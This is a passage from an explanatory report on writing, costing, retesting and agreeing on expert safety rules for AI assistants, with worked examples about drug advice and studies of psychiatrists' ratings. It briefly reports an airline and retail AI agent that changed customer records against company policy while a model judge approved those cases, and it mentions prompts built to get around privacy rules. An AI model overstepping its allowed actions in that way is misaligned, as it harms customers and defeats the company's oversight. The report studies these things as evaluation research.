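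Every safety rule should have a recorded reason and an owner. Only 0.9% of the instructions in Chakrabarti's collection included a reason, although TEIRESIAS was already prompting experts for one in the 1970s. Agent Gym stores who approved each rule, when, and for which cases. It also backs up all the rules before each change, so staff can undo a bad change.

The reason given for the pharmacist's rule might be "the assistant told a user to stop apixaban before dental work, against current guidance". Her successor could then check whether the guidance has changed. The check requires the right expertise, so a rule also needs an owner.

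A new model is a good time to retest old rules. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date for a retest. *Cortex* repeated its measurements with the stronger model and found that two of the four items in its set could be removed. But an upgrade alone isn't enough reason to delete a rule without testing it. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared older and newer models from the same families in 12 pairings and found no significant difference in how much they gained from revised instructions.

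Retesting is much harder for rare failures than for common ones. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in 100, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure, which would cost about $35 at the same rate. For fewer than one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs, which would cost about $3,500, and somebody has to judge the results.

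Automatic retirement can also remove useful rules. In a test on simulated shopping tasks, *MetaAct* (2026) kept a lesson after three uses only if the agent had succeeded at least half the time. The agent's normal success rate was 22%, so even a lesson that doubled it would probably have missed this cutoff. The agent's score rose by 3.3 points when the original lessons were kept unchanged, but by only 0.08 points with automatic retirement.

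Safety rules are especially likely to fail tests like this, because a rule against a rare disaster may have nothing to block for years. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning.

When an owner retires a rule, switching it off is safer than deleting it. *SkillCycle* (2026) deactivates a retired rule but keeps its full text in an archive. The pharmacist should also keep the original apixaban conversation among the regression tests. If a later model again tells people to stop their tablets, the test will fail and she can switch the rule back on.

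## What expert-written rules cost

The computing needed to retest a safety rule is usually cheap. The larger costs are people's time and the harm from false blocks.

Before a rule takes effect, someone has to find and diagnose the failure, write the rule, get a second expert to review it, and test it. This work happens once, but upkeep and false blocks continue for as long as the rule is in force.

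### Cost per failure prevented

A company can compare rules by what each one costs for every failure it prevents:

cost per failure prevented = (one-off cost + upkeep + harm from false blocks) ÷ failures prevented

The company has to measure upkeep, false blocks and prevented failures over the same period, such as the time it expects to keep the rule.

The table below compares two rules over two years, using invented numbers. One is the pharmacist's rule about blood thinners, which in the earlier example blocked 60 of every 1,000 answers, 40 of them harmful. If the assistant gives 5,000 such answers a year, the rule prevents 200 failures and causes 100 false blocks annually. The other rule corrects the dose of a drug that few people take, and it prevents one failure a year. An expert's time costs $2 a minute, and each false block costs a user $2 in wasted effort.

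| | Blood-thinner rule | Rare-drug rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and diagnosing the failure | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Writing | 45 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Second review | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Testing | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
| One-off cost | $360 | $90 |
| Upkeep | $240 | $120 |
| Harm from false blocks | $400 | $20 |
| Total | $1,000 | $230 |
| Failures prevented | 400 | 2 |
| Cost per failure prevented | $2.50 | $115 |

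The rare-drug rule took a quarter of the time to produce but costs 46 times as much per failure prevented.

The rare-drug rule could still be better value, because the formula counts all failures equally. Suppose the bad advice about blood thinners seriously injures one in 1,000 people who get it, and the wrong dose of the rare drug seriously injures half. Preventing one serious injury would then cost $2,500 with the blood-thinner rule and $230 with the rare-drug rule.

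False blocks can outweigh all the other costs. If the pharmacist worded her condition too broadly and the rule stopped 2,000 acceptable answers a year instead of 100, the harm from false blocks would rise from $400 to $8,000. An extra hour narrowing the condition would cost $120 and save $7,600. But users bear most of that harm, so a company that looks only at its own budget may not think the hour is worthwhile.

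The number of failures prevented is also hard to measure. A log shows how often a rule blocked an answer, but an expert has to judge a sample of the blocked answers to estimate how many were harmful.

### Published figures for writing rules

Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, studied how to turn policy documents, including the EU AI Act and the US health privacy rule, into rules that software can use. They estimate that the manual work typically takes an experienced annotator 5–8 minutes per rule, but they did not time it. For their reference set, two annotators worked on each passage separately and a senior reviewer settled disagreements, so a rule made that way would take at least 10–16 minutes of combined working time.

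Those annotators also worked from text in which lawmakers or companies had already decided what to require, whereas the pharmacist has to decide that herself before she can write anything.

Software maintainers took longer. Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents write user documentation for open-source software in *DOGBENCH*, and asked maintainers of some of the projects to help create rubrics. Each rubric took 30–60 minutes. The maintainers first commented on sample documentation, and a language model turned their comments into draft criteria. They then edited and approved every criterion and used the rubric to judge the samples. It isn't clear whether the 30–60 minutes covers all of these steps. The rubrics averaged between ten and eleven criteria, so each criterion took about three to six minutes.

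In law, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid Chinese legal experts $44.10–$73.50 each per question to write a model answer and a rubric for *LEXRUBRIC*. Three experts worked on every question, and the 872 questions cost about $154,000, or $177 each. The final test has 649 questions, partly because they removed those whose rubrics couldn't separate good answers from bad ones. That raises the cost to about $237 per usable question, or $12.50 per criterion. At that price per criterion, HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would have cost about $600,000.

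All of these figures are well above the 77 seconds that pathologists spent on each ripple-down rule.

None of these figures includes diagnosing a failure in an AI system. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), which asked ten security specialists to assess rules that a language model had written for detecting attacks on computer networks. When participants rejected a rule, they rated the effort needed to fix it at 4.25 out of 5 on average. One said that an engineer would first have to "research the vulnerability from the ground up". Nobody timed this work, but the comment suggests that understanding a problem can take much longer than writing the rule.

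If diagnosis takes an hour and writing takes five minutes, halving the writing time saves less than 4% of the expert's time. Showing the expert fewer cases, or learning more from each one, could save much more.

### Asking for one rule that covers many failures

*SYNACT* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) describes a method for choosing which of an agent's decisions to show an expert. The agent attempts the same task eight times, and the software looks for points where the agent faced the same situation but acted differently. It then checks whether the different actions led to different results.

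Suppose the invoice agent processes one plumber's bill eight times. In four runs it looks for the authorisation form first and rejects the bill, and in the other four it looks at the amount first and approves it. The agent's choice of first check seems to decide the result, so it is worth an expert's attention.

SynAct scores each decision by the mutual information between the action, A, and the outcome, O:

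I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Before we know what the agent checked first, approval and rejection are equally likely, so H(O) is 1 bit. Once we know, no uncertainty remains, so H(O | A) is 0 and the decision scores 1 bit. If the agent had approved the bill in all eight runs, H(O) would be 0 and the decision would also score 0, because the order of the checks made no difference.

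The score doesn't depend on knowing the right answer, so it can pick out useful decisions even when every run fails, provided the runs fail in different ways. From one set of simulated crafting tasks, SynAct selected 49, including 20 that the agent had failed every time.

However, this method can miss a mistake that the agent makes consistently, because SynAct needs at least two different actions to compare, each taken in at least two of the eight runs. If the assistant told everyone to stop taking apixaban, there would be nothing to compare. The method can also miss rare mistakes, because an action that the agent takes 10% of the time has only a 19% chance of appearing in two or more of eight runs. A company would still need complaints and reviews to find both kinds of mistake.

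SynAct sends the expert all the chosen decisions at once. The expert looks for recurring mistakes, then writes a rule of two to four lines and a description of the mistakes it should prevent. In the experiments, the expert was Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how much effort the work would take a person.

A model can read 49 cases in a single request, whereas a pharmacist who spent five minutes on each would need about four hours. She would write one rule instead of 49, but she would still have to understand the cases.

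With the model as expert, accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of four agent models and four sets of tasks, by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round. Taking the best of ten rounds for each combination raises the average gain to 11.7 points, but this overstates the benefit because the best round is known only after testing. SynAct's way of choosing decisions may not have contributed much, since in the final version choosing them at random gave indistinguishable gains after one round. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by giving its expert a random batch of failures and asking for one rule.

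Pooling failures can produce a rule that applies too widely. When the agent always had the rule in its instructions, it failed 32 to 36 database tasks that it had solved without the rule. SynAct avoids this by letting the agent try each task without the rule first. If the attempt fails, a model checks whether the agent made the mistake the expert described. The agent retries with the rule only if it did.

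This arrangement couldn't have broken any solved tasks, because the test's own checker identified successful attempts and SynAct left them alone. A medical assistant has no such checker, so it would have to decide whether to apply the rule without knowing whether its first answer was right, and some of the damage would probably return.

### Having a model write the first draft

Drafting is the cheapest part of the work to automate. Datla and colleagues built a program that converted four policy documents into 385 rules for about $20, or roughly five cents per rule. They estimate that writing a rule by hand takes 5–8 minutes, so the same work would take 32–51 hours.

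The researchers describe the program's rules as closely matching those of human annotators, but in the main evaluation, the contents of the two sets of rules scored only 0.24–0.30 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The program found relevant passages fairly well, but its rules often differed from the annotators' on details such as conditions and required evidence. It also sometimes softened or dropped qualifying words, and dropping an "unless" can make a sensible rule cause many false blocks.

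Imperfect rules can still be useful. Datla and colleagues added three rules based on the health privacy law to an assistant and gave it 60 prompts, many designed to get around the rules. Violations fell from 34% to 5%, according to a language model that judged the answers. They didn't report how often the rules blocked acceptable answers.

In the DoGBench study, models researched each documentation task, wrote a rubric, and debated disputed criteria with a second model. The maintainers wrote their own rubrics without seeing the models' versions. The models' rubrics covered 220 of the maintainers' 242 criteria (91%), missed 17, and conflicted with five.

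A maintainer who reviewed the models' rubrics instead of writing her own would have to read 361 criteria, about 50% more than the maintainers wrote. Only 60% of these matched something in the maintainers' rubrics. More than half of the unmatched criteria were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as a ban on invented commands. When experts later looked at the models' rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of. Having models draft a rubric can therefore improve it as well as save time.

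The 17 missing criteria are a greater concern for safety. A reviewer can delete a bad criterion when she sees it, but nothing in the draft shows her what the model left out. The gaps were not all minor. When Liu and colleagues weighted the maintainers' criteria by importance, the models' rubrics still covered only 89%. A pharmacist could protect against this by writing down her most important requirements before she opens the draft, though this would take a few minutes and give up part of the saving.

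Security specialists had more serious complaints about the model's drafts. In the study by Di Filippo and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote rules for Snort, a program that searches network traffic for signs of an attack. The model usually got the notation right, and Snort accepted 85% of its rules. But only 37.5% of the specialists' assessments were positive, and more than 70% of the time, they said they would not use the rule as it stood.

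The specialists objected mainly to what the rules looked for. One rule was supposed to detect attempts to guess passwords for a remote-login service but examined file-sharing traffic. Others were so general that ordinary traffic would have set them off. The researchers had already removed rules with obvious fabrications before the specialists saw them, so the unfiltered drafts were probably worse. Newer models might do better than DeepSeek-R1 70B.

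This sample was small, and only four of the ten participants had at least three years' experience with this kind of software. Those four rejected the rules in 11 of 16 assessments and gave detailed reasons even for large networks. Less experienced participants tended to examine only part of a rule when there was more information to consider. If this pattern holds more widely, a company can't save much by giving the review to a junior colleague.

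The specialists thought models could help check notation and explain existing rules. One who had used a model to help write rules said that "the detection characteristics were provided by me". For the blood-thinner rule, the pharmacist would similarly decide which drugs and situations to cover, and the model would put her decision into the required format. Dividing the work this way would also avoid some problems with AIR's model-written rules, which detected fewer incidents than the hand-written ones.

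The shortest review time comes from a study of household robots. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o turn 20 general safety principles into rules, which someone then checked in about an hour, or three minutes per rule. One rule requires the robot to clean a dusty or stained surface before putting food on it.

This hour was so productive partly because most adults can judge whether a household rule makes sense, so the reviewer may not have needed special training. It also helped that the rules used a small fixed vocabulary, with eight states such as "hot" and "open" and three relations such as "next to". Somebody had to design that vocabulary first, and a hospital would need a much larger one.

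The rules applied to only about 80% of the 388 hazards in the test. A small model completed 18.4% of tasks safely without the rules and 28.1% with them. The figure rose to 48.7% when the robot also had instructions on how and when to deal with each hazard, which it learned from its own successes and failures. Early versions of these instructions sometimes made the robot turn off a tap before the cup was full. The hour of checking covers only the rules, not these instructions.

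### Letting non-experts write the rules

Before language models could draft rules, researchers tried to save experts' time by recruiting members of the public. *Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019) studied an AI system that chooses hints for students. Education experts wrote the hints, while paid online workers decided when each would be safe to use. A hint that suits one problem could mislead a student working on another.

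In the simplest version, a worker saw a student's situation and a hint, then answered yes or no. The first results were surprisingly poor. Mandel and colleagues tried several ways to improve them without using much of the experts' time. One was to replace the hint with a message telling the worker how many questions remained. Anyone who approved this message as a hint wasn't paying attention, so the researchers could exclude their answers.

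Another version required workers to explain why they approved a hint, but not why they rejected one. A careless worker would then tend to reject hints, which is the safer mistake if the worst result is that a student gets no hint. The same design would be riskier in medicine, where withholding urgent advice can also hurt someone.

Judging every combination of hint and situation takes too long when there are thousands of them. The researchers therefore built a second interface in which workers wrote rules for when a hint was safe. Workers didn't need to program, and they could see the effect of a rule almost immediately. A larger share of the uses they approved were safe than with the yes-or-no version, and the work cost much less.

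The experts still had to write each hint and identify at least one situation where it applied. In earlier research, online workers wrote the hints, and experts had to filter and revise them extensively before anyone could use them. The workers did better when they only had to decide where an expert's hint applied.

Non-experts could similarly help with the pharmacist's rule, for instance by listing the names and misspellings people use for apixaban. This would reduce missed cases without taking up her time, but few non-experts would have noticed the original failure.

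## How far experts agree

It takes an expert to notice that a fluent answer is dangerous, but another expert might judge the same answer differently. A second pharmacist reading the apixaban conversation might agree that the assistant's answer was unacceptable and accept the first pharmacist's rule to refer the user to the prescriber. If she had written the rule, though, she might have told the assistant to ask about heart valves first.

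A company that relies on experts needs to know whether they give the same verdict on an answer, whether they accept a rule that a colleague wrote, and whether they would have written the same rule on their own. Most of the research is about verdicts, with a little on acceptance and almost none on authorship.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two experts give the same verdict. It can be high even when the verdicts are unrelated to the quality of the answers. Two pharmacists who each rejected 5% of answers at random would agree about 90% of the time.

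Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. Suppose two pharmacists judge the same 200 answers and each rejects 60 of them, or 30%.

| | Second pharmacist rejects | Second pharmacist accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist rejects | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| First pharmacist accepts | 25 | 115 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

They agree on 150 answers, or 75%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would reject 30% × 30% = 9% of the answers and both would accept 70% × 70% = 49%, so they would agree on 58% by chance. Kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

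κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Agreement on which answers to reject also matters for safety. Of the 85 answers that at least one pharmacist rejected, both rejected only 35.

The same raw agreement can produce very different kappa values. With 75% agreement, kappa would be 0.50 if each pharmacist rejected half the answers, and 0.02 if each rejected 15%.

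Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of experts, even if some of them skip some answers. It compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect if they shuffled the ratings among the answers:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For the 200 answers above, alpha is 0.41, almost the same as kappa. On a five-point scale, alpha can also count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

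Correcting for chance can greatly lower measured agreement. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors independently graded students' academic writing. Their raw agreement, with partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.787, but alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.198. On several criteria, more than 90% of the work received the same grade, so even careless grading would have produced high raw agreement.

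The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variation between answers ÷ (variation between answers + variation between experts + all other variation)

If one psychiatrist always scored a point lower than another, their scores would correlate perfectly, but the version of the ICC used below would be lower because it counts differences in strictness as disagreement.

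Agreement statistics don't show whether the verdicts are right. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a language model judge 2,160 conversations in which an AI agent served airline and retail customers. When the model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had changed a customer's records against company policy, and the model approved at least ten of them.

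### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how far three certified psychiatrists agreed about AI answers on mental health. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users about problems such as psychosis, suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

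The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rubric, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences. Each then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
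| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| All factors together | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Jafari and colleagues follow conventions that treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor and data with an alpha below 0.67 as too unreliable to draw conclusions from. For a single psychiatrist, every factor fell below both thresholds. Differences between the answers accounted for only about 27% of the variation in all the scores.

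These figures are compatible with the psychiatrists giving similar scores to most answers. Jafari and colleagues also calculated the mean absolute deviation, which is how far the three scores lay, on average, from their mean. It averaged between 0.46 and 0.60 points, depending on the type of risk. If two psychiatrists give an answer a 4 and the third gives it a 3, the deviation is 0.44. Differences of this size can still produce a poor ICC if the answers are similar in quality, just as kappa falls when nearly every answer gets the same verdict.

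Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was widest on suicide and self-harm, though their figures show slightly more disagreement on answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The average deviation was 0.602 for those answers, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points.

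Psychiatrists often disagree even about patients they have met, so some disagreement was to be expected. In trials of the current American diagnostic manual, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

### What the interviews revealed

The psychiatrists differed in consistent ways. Psychiatrist A scored an answer higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The widest gap was on boundaries, or how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

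In interviews after the scoring, C said an answer earned a high score for boundaries only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues trace the pattern to different clinical philosophies. Expert A put safety first and asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold answer could be a serious failure. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, and thought an AI had to be explicit about its limits because it has so little information about either.

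This explanation fits the scores for boundaries well. It is less certain for the rest, because the study had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy and can't separate a philosophy from one person's habits. The psychiatrists also explained their scores afterwards and may have given reasons they hadn't used when scoring. Nobody scored the same answer twice, so some of the variation could be ordinary inconsistency.

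The harm scores are another problem because Jafari and colleagues describe them in two incompatible ways. They first define 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treat a high harm score as a sign of more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, averaging more than 4.7. If high scores mean more harm, C was the strictest psychiatrist throughout, which supports the idea of a coherent philosophy. If 5 is the best score, C thought the answers less harmful than the other psychiatrists did.

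Agreement also depended on which model wrote the answers. The average deviation for boundaries was 0.92 points on GPT-5's answers and 0.76 on Grok-4's. A company that measures agreement among its experts would therefore need to measure it again after changing models.

### Why other studies found more agreement

When clinicians rated mental health answers for OpenAI in October 2025, they agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, a level the company called fair. OpenAI doesn't say how often the clinicians rejected answers, so these figures aren't enough to calculate kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance. If each clinician rejected half the answers, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rejected 15%, it would be between −0.14 and 0.10.

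Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement in a study of psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*. Three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists advised on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people then each applied all seven criteria to 64 answers. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.80, usually considered substantial.

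However, neither rater had clinical training, which may have made agreement easier because they had no clinical philosophy of their own to set against the criteria. The researchers had also tried the criteria on a few spare examples and rewritten the criteria that raters disagreed on. Pooling the seven criteria may also have raised kappa, since raters can agree that almost every answer meets one criterion and almost none meets another. The result is good evidence that two people can apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't show that two psychiatrists would.

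*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on legal and financial questions. For 101 questions, two qualified experts judged whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each yes-or-no criterion in a rubric. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59.

| Study | Who judged | What they decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | How good each answer was on eight factors, from 1 to 5 | ICC 0.09–0.30 |
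| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Whether each answer was desirable | 71–77% raw agreement |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Experts in law and finance | Whether each answer met each criterion | Kappa 0.59 |
| Reese and colleagues | Two people without clinical training | Whether each answer met each of seven criteria | Kappa 0.80 |

The studies used different statistics, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The differences still make sense, because checking whether an answer contains something is easier than judging how good it is. Some yes-or-no criteria are also clearer than others. When Reese and colleagues had language models apply their criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human verdicts perfectly on whether an answer failed to suggest professional help. On whether an answer embellished a delusion, the majority verdict of three models reached a kappa of only 0.34.

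Narrower criteria might have helped the psychiatrists too. They could have recorded whether each answer included a reminder that it came from an AI and whether it included a suggestion to seek professional help, instead of scoring boundaries from 1 to 5. A and C would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about whether the reminder was necessary, but whoever wrote the rule could have seen that disagreement and addressed it directly.

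### Accepting a rule that someone else wrote

Experts seem to accept one another's rules much more readily than they reach the same verdicts. For PRBench, 182 professionals wrote questions from their own work and 19,356 criteria for judging the answers. An independent expert then marked each criterion in a finished rubric as agree or disagree, and Akyürek and colleagues report 93.9% agreement.

Before the experts saw the questions and rubrics, a second expert had reviewed and edited each one, and software had checked that the criteria were clear and self-contained. The experts still rejected 6.1% of the criteria, or about one per rubric, since the rubrics averaged almost 18 criteria.

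The 93.9% is also not corrected for chance or for the reviewer's general willingness to approve. Kappa wouldn't help much, because the author of a criterion always approves it. One way to test the reviewers would be to slip in some faulty criteria and count how many they caught.

Approving a criterion is easier than writing one because the reviewer only has to decide whether it is reasonable, and many different rules can be. The second pharmacist can accept "refer the user to the prescriber" even if she would have started with a question about heart valves. A reviewer may also overlook what is missing, which is why it was risky to have models draft rubrics for maintainers to check.

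Experts who accept a criterion may still apply it differently. A kappa of 0.59 is well short of perfect agreement, even though colleagues had almost always approved the criteria the experts were applying. Two lawyers can agree that an answer should "explain the main risk to the client" but disagree about whether a particular paragraph does so.

### Would experts write the same rule?

No published study appears to have asked several experts to write safety rules independently for the same AI failure and then compared the results, though some have come close. The five dietitians in the study by Szymanski and colleagues wrote criteria for answers to the same prompts, but the study mainly compared dietitians, lay people and language models. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two experts revised a guide to labelling conversations, but each worked on different labels, so the study can't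 show whether they would have changed the same entry in the same way.

The nearest evidence comes from language models. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), models scored the same work after each had written its own rubric. The average correlation between their scores was 0.22 with one model and 0.25 with another, compared with about 0.59 when the evaluators used identical rubrics. Much of the apparent agreement between evaluators may therefore come from giving them the same rubric.

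Even a single author can produce rubrics that lead to different results. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), the same model wrote three rubrics for each programming task. The rubrics looked alike, averaging between 10.4 and 10.5 criteria each time. But when a judge used them to score 400 pieces of code, the scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated scorings with the same rubric. Human experts might be more or less consistent than these models.

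Two sets of rules that clinicians helped to shape also conflict. OpenAI's model answer to the man who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts contradicts the delusion, offers advice on calming down and invites him to keep talking. All three count against an answer under the criteria from Reese and colleagues, which treat challenging a delusion as unhelpful, advice beyond a referral as risky, and further conversation as something that could strengthen the belief. Yet Reese and colleagues also cite guidance for clinicians that favours encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs.

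Two groups with clinical advisers reached nearly opposite rules for the same kind of case. The comparison is informal, since the groups were not responding to the same failure and the researchers or the company made the final decisions. It still suggests that the choice of clinicians can greatly affect a rule's content.

A proper, fairly simple test would have ten pharmacists each read the apixaban conversation and write a rule without conferring. Researchers could then run all ten rules on the same 1,000 conversations and use alpha to measure how consistently the rules blocked the same answers. Comparing the rules' effects would be more useful than comparing their wording, because rules with very different wording can block the same answers, and one extra word can change which answers a rule blocks.

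### Helping experts agree

Teams usually try to reduce disagreement between experts. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on models that Thomson Reuters built for work such as law and tax, describes a typical workflow. Experts judge a set of practice examples, compare their verdicts and reconcile the differences. The team then updates the guidelines to cover whatever caused the disagreement. If the experts still can't agree on a case, a neutral person breaks the tie.

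Clarifying the guidelines works well when their wording causes the disagreement. Suppose two pharmacists disagree about an answer on aspirin because only one of them thinks the rule about blood thinners covers aspirin. They may agree completely on what is safe. Adding "including aspirin" or "except aspirin" to the rule would settle the question for this case and every later one.

Experts can leave some disagreements to settle later. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, they set aside cases they couldn't resolve and returned to them after other cases had made the guide clearer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) has a senior expert settle each disputed case but also treats repeated disagreement as a reason to revise the instructions.

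*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, shows that careful preparation can help annotators agree. Domain experts revised the guidelines, and two annotators then labelled a pilot set independently. The team discussed disagreements, changed the guidelines and repeated the pilot until agreement was stable. In the main round, weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.75 for logic and 0.71 for realism.

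Agreement reached through discussion may not last when someone new joins. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all gave the same verdict on 62% of items. In the next round, a psychology PhD student replaced a psychology professor, and agreement fell to 39%. The student found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The original three annotators may have developed a shared understanding that the written instructions didn't convey.

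Teams should therefore test revised guidelines on experts who weren't part of the discussion. The *ShiJianBench* team had two new annotators apply its guidelines to 30 conversations, and they agreed at least as well as the original pair had. If newcomers to the pharmacists' group kept reading the aspirin rule differently, the rule would still need work, even if the pharmacists who wrote it agreed on what it meant.

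It is harder to prove that unclear guidelines didn't cause a disagreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 examples to find gaps in its guidelines before five people labelled each item. All five chose different labels for only about 1% of items, and the researchers concluded that the guidelines were clear and the remaining disagreements were genuine. But five people choosing at random among five equally likely labels would all differ only about 4% of the time, so the 1% figure is weak evidence that the guidelines were clear.

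### When averaging hides a real disagreement

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have resolved the psychiatrists' disagreement. The psychiatrists had already attended a calibration session, and the researchers worry that a longer one would have led them to conform to the group's view. The interviews also suggested that the psychiatrists understood the rubric but had different ideas of good care. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," so an adjudicator can't easily correct that difference.

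Their first reason is weaker than the others. Ninety minutes isn't long, and the psychiatrists didn't go through repeated rounds of scoring and revision. A clearer definition of boundaries could probably have removed much of the confusion over that score, but it would not have settled whether an assistant must keep reminding users that it is an AI.

When experts disagree in this way, averaging can produce a rule that none of them supports. Suppose two psychiatrists score three possible answers to a distressed user.

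| Answer | First psychiatrist | Second psychiatrist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reminder that it is an AI | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Warm reply with no reminder | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Warm reply with a vague disclaimer at the end | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

If engineers train a model on the average scores, it will learn to add vague disclaimers, although neither psychiatrist gave that answer the top score. Such a compromise is sometimes sensible, because both sides can accept it. But the company should choose it only after asking whether a vague disclaimer does any good, not just because it has the highest average.

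Adding experts wouldn't solve the problem. The formula that links the two ICC columns in the psychiatrists' results implies that an average of nine similar psychiatrists would reach 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability, and that boundaries would require 32. Those averages would be stable but could still describe a position that none of the psychiatrists would defend.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and keeping their ratings separate. They would still average scores on factors where the experts agree well enough. Some training methods can learn from several experts' ratings without merging them first. For a tool with a narrow purpose, such as a crisis line, a company could give more weight to experts whose approach suits it.

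Disagreement among experts is harder to handle in a general assistant, because its next user could be anyone. The assistant also has to give one answer, so someone must still choose between the experts' views. The company can keep a record of the alternatives and of who chose. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, such questions go to a larger group of experts, whose decision settles the label but doesn't show that the minority is wrong.

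### Matching the response to the cause

Before choosing either approach, a company has to find out why its experts disagree. It can often do this by asking each expert to explain their verdict.

| Cause of the disagreement | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | The pharmacists disagree about whether "blood thinner" includes aspirin | Clarify the rule and test it on experts who didn't help write it |
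| Different knowledge | One pharmacist hasn't seen new guidance on apixaban | Check the evidence together |
| Different assumptions about the user | One pictures a user with a metal heart valve and the other a user without | Have the assistant ask, or write an exception rule |
| Different values | One psychiatrist wants constant reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and another thinks they drive people away | Record both positions and have a named person decide |

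Experts can easily seem to disagree about values when they are making different assumptions about the user. Psychiatrist B told the researchers that the same answer could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that each rater had to imagine who was receiving it. Two experts who picture different people may both be right, and each may have supplied a condition missing from the other's rule, which would be lost if their scores were averaged.

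When the experts really want different things, Jafari and colleagues suggest that the system behave more cautiously or pass the case to a person. That is reasonable for a rare emergency when someone is available to take over. But psychiatrists can disagree about what caution means. Ending a conversation and giving a crisis number may protect one user but cut off another who has no access to a therapist and nobody else to talk to.

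## The risks of relying on one expert

A company can avoid most disagreements between experts by letting one person decide. This is often sensible for a small team, but it leaves that person's mistakes unchecked.

### The case for one expert

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers how to test AI products, advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" over quality (*How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?*, hamel.dev, 2025). This would be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert can listen to colleagues but makes the final decision.

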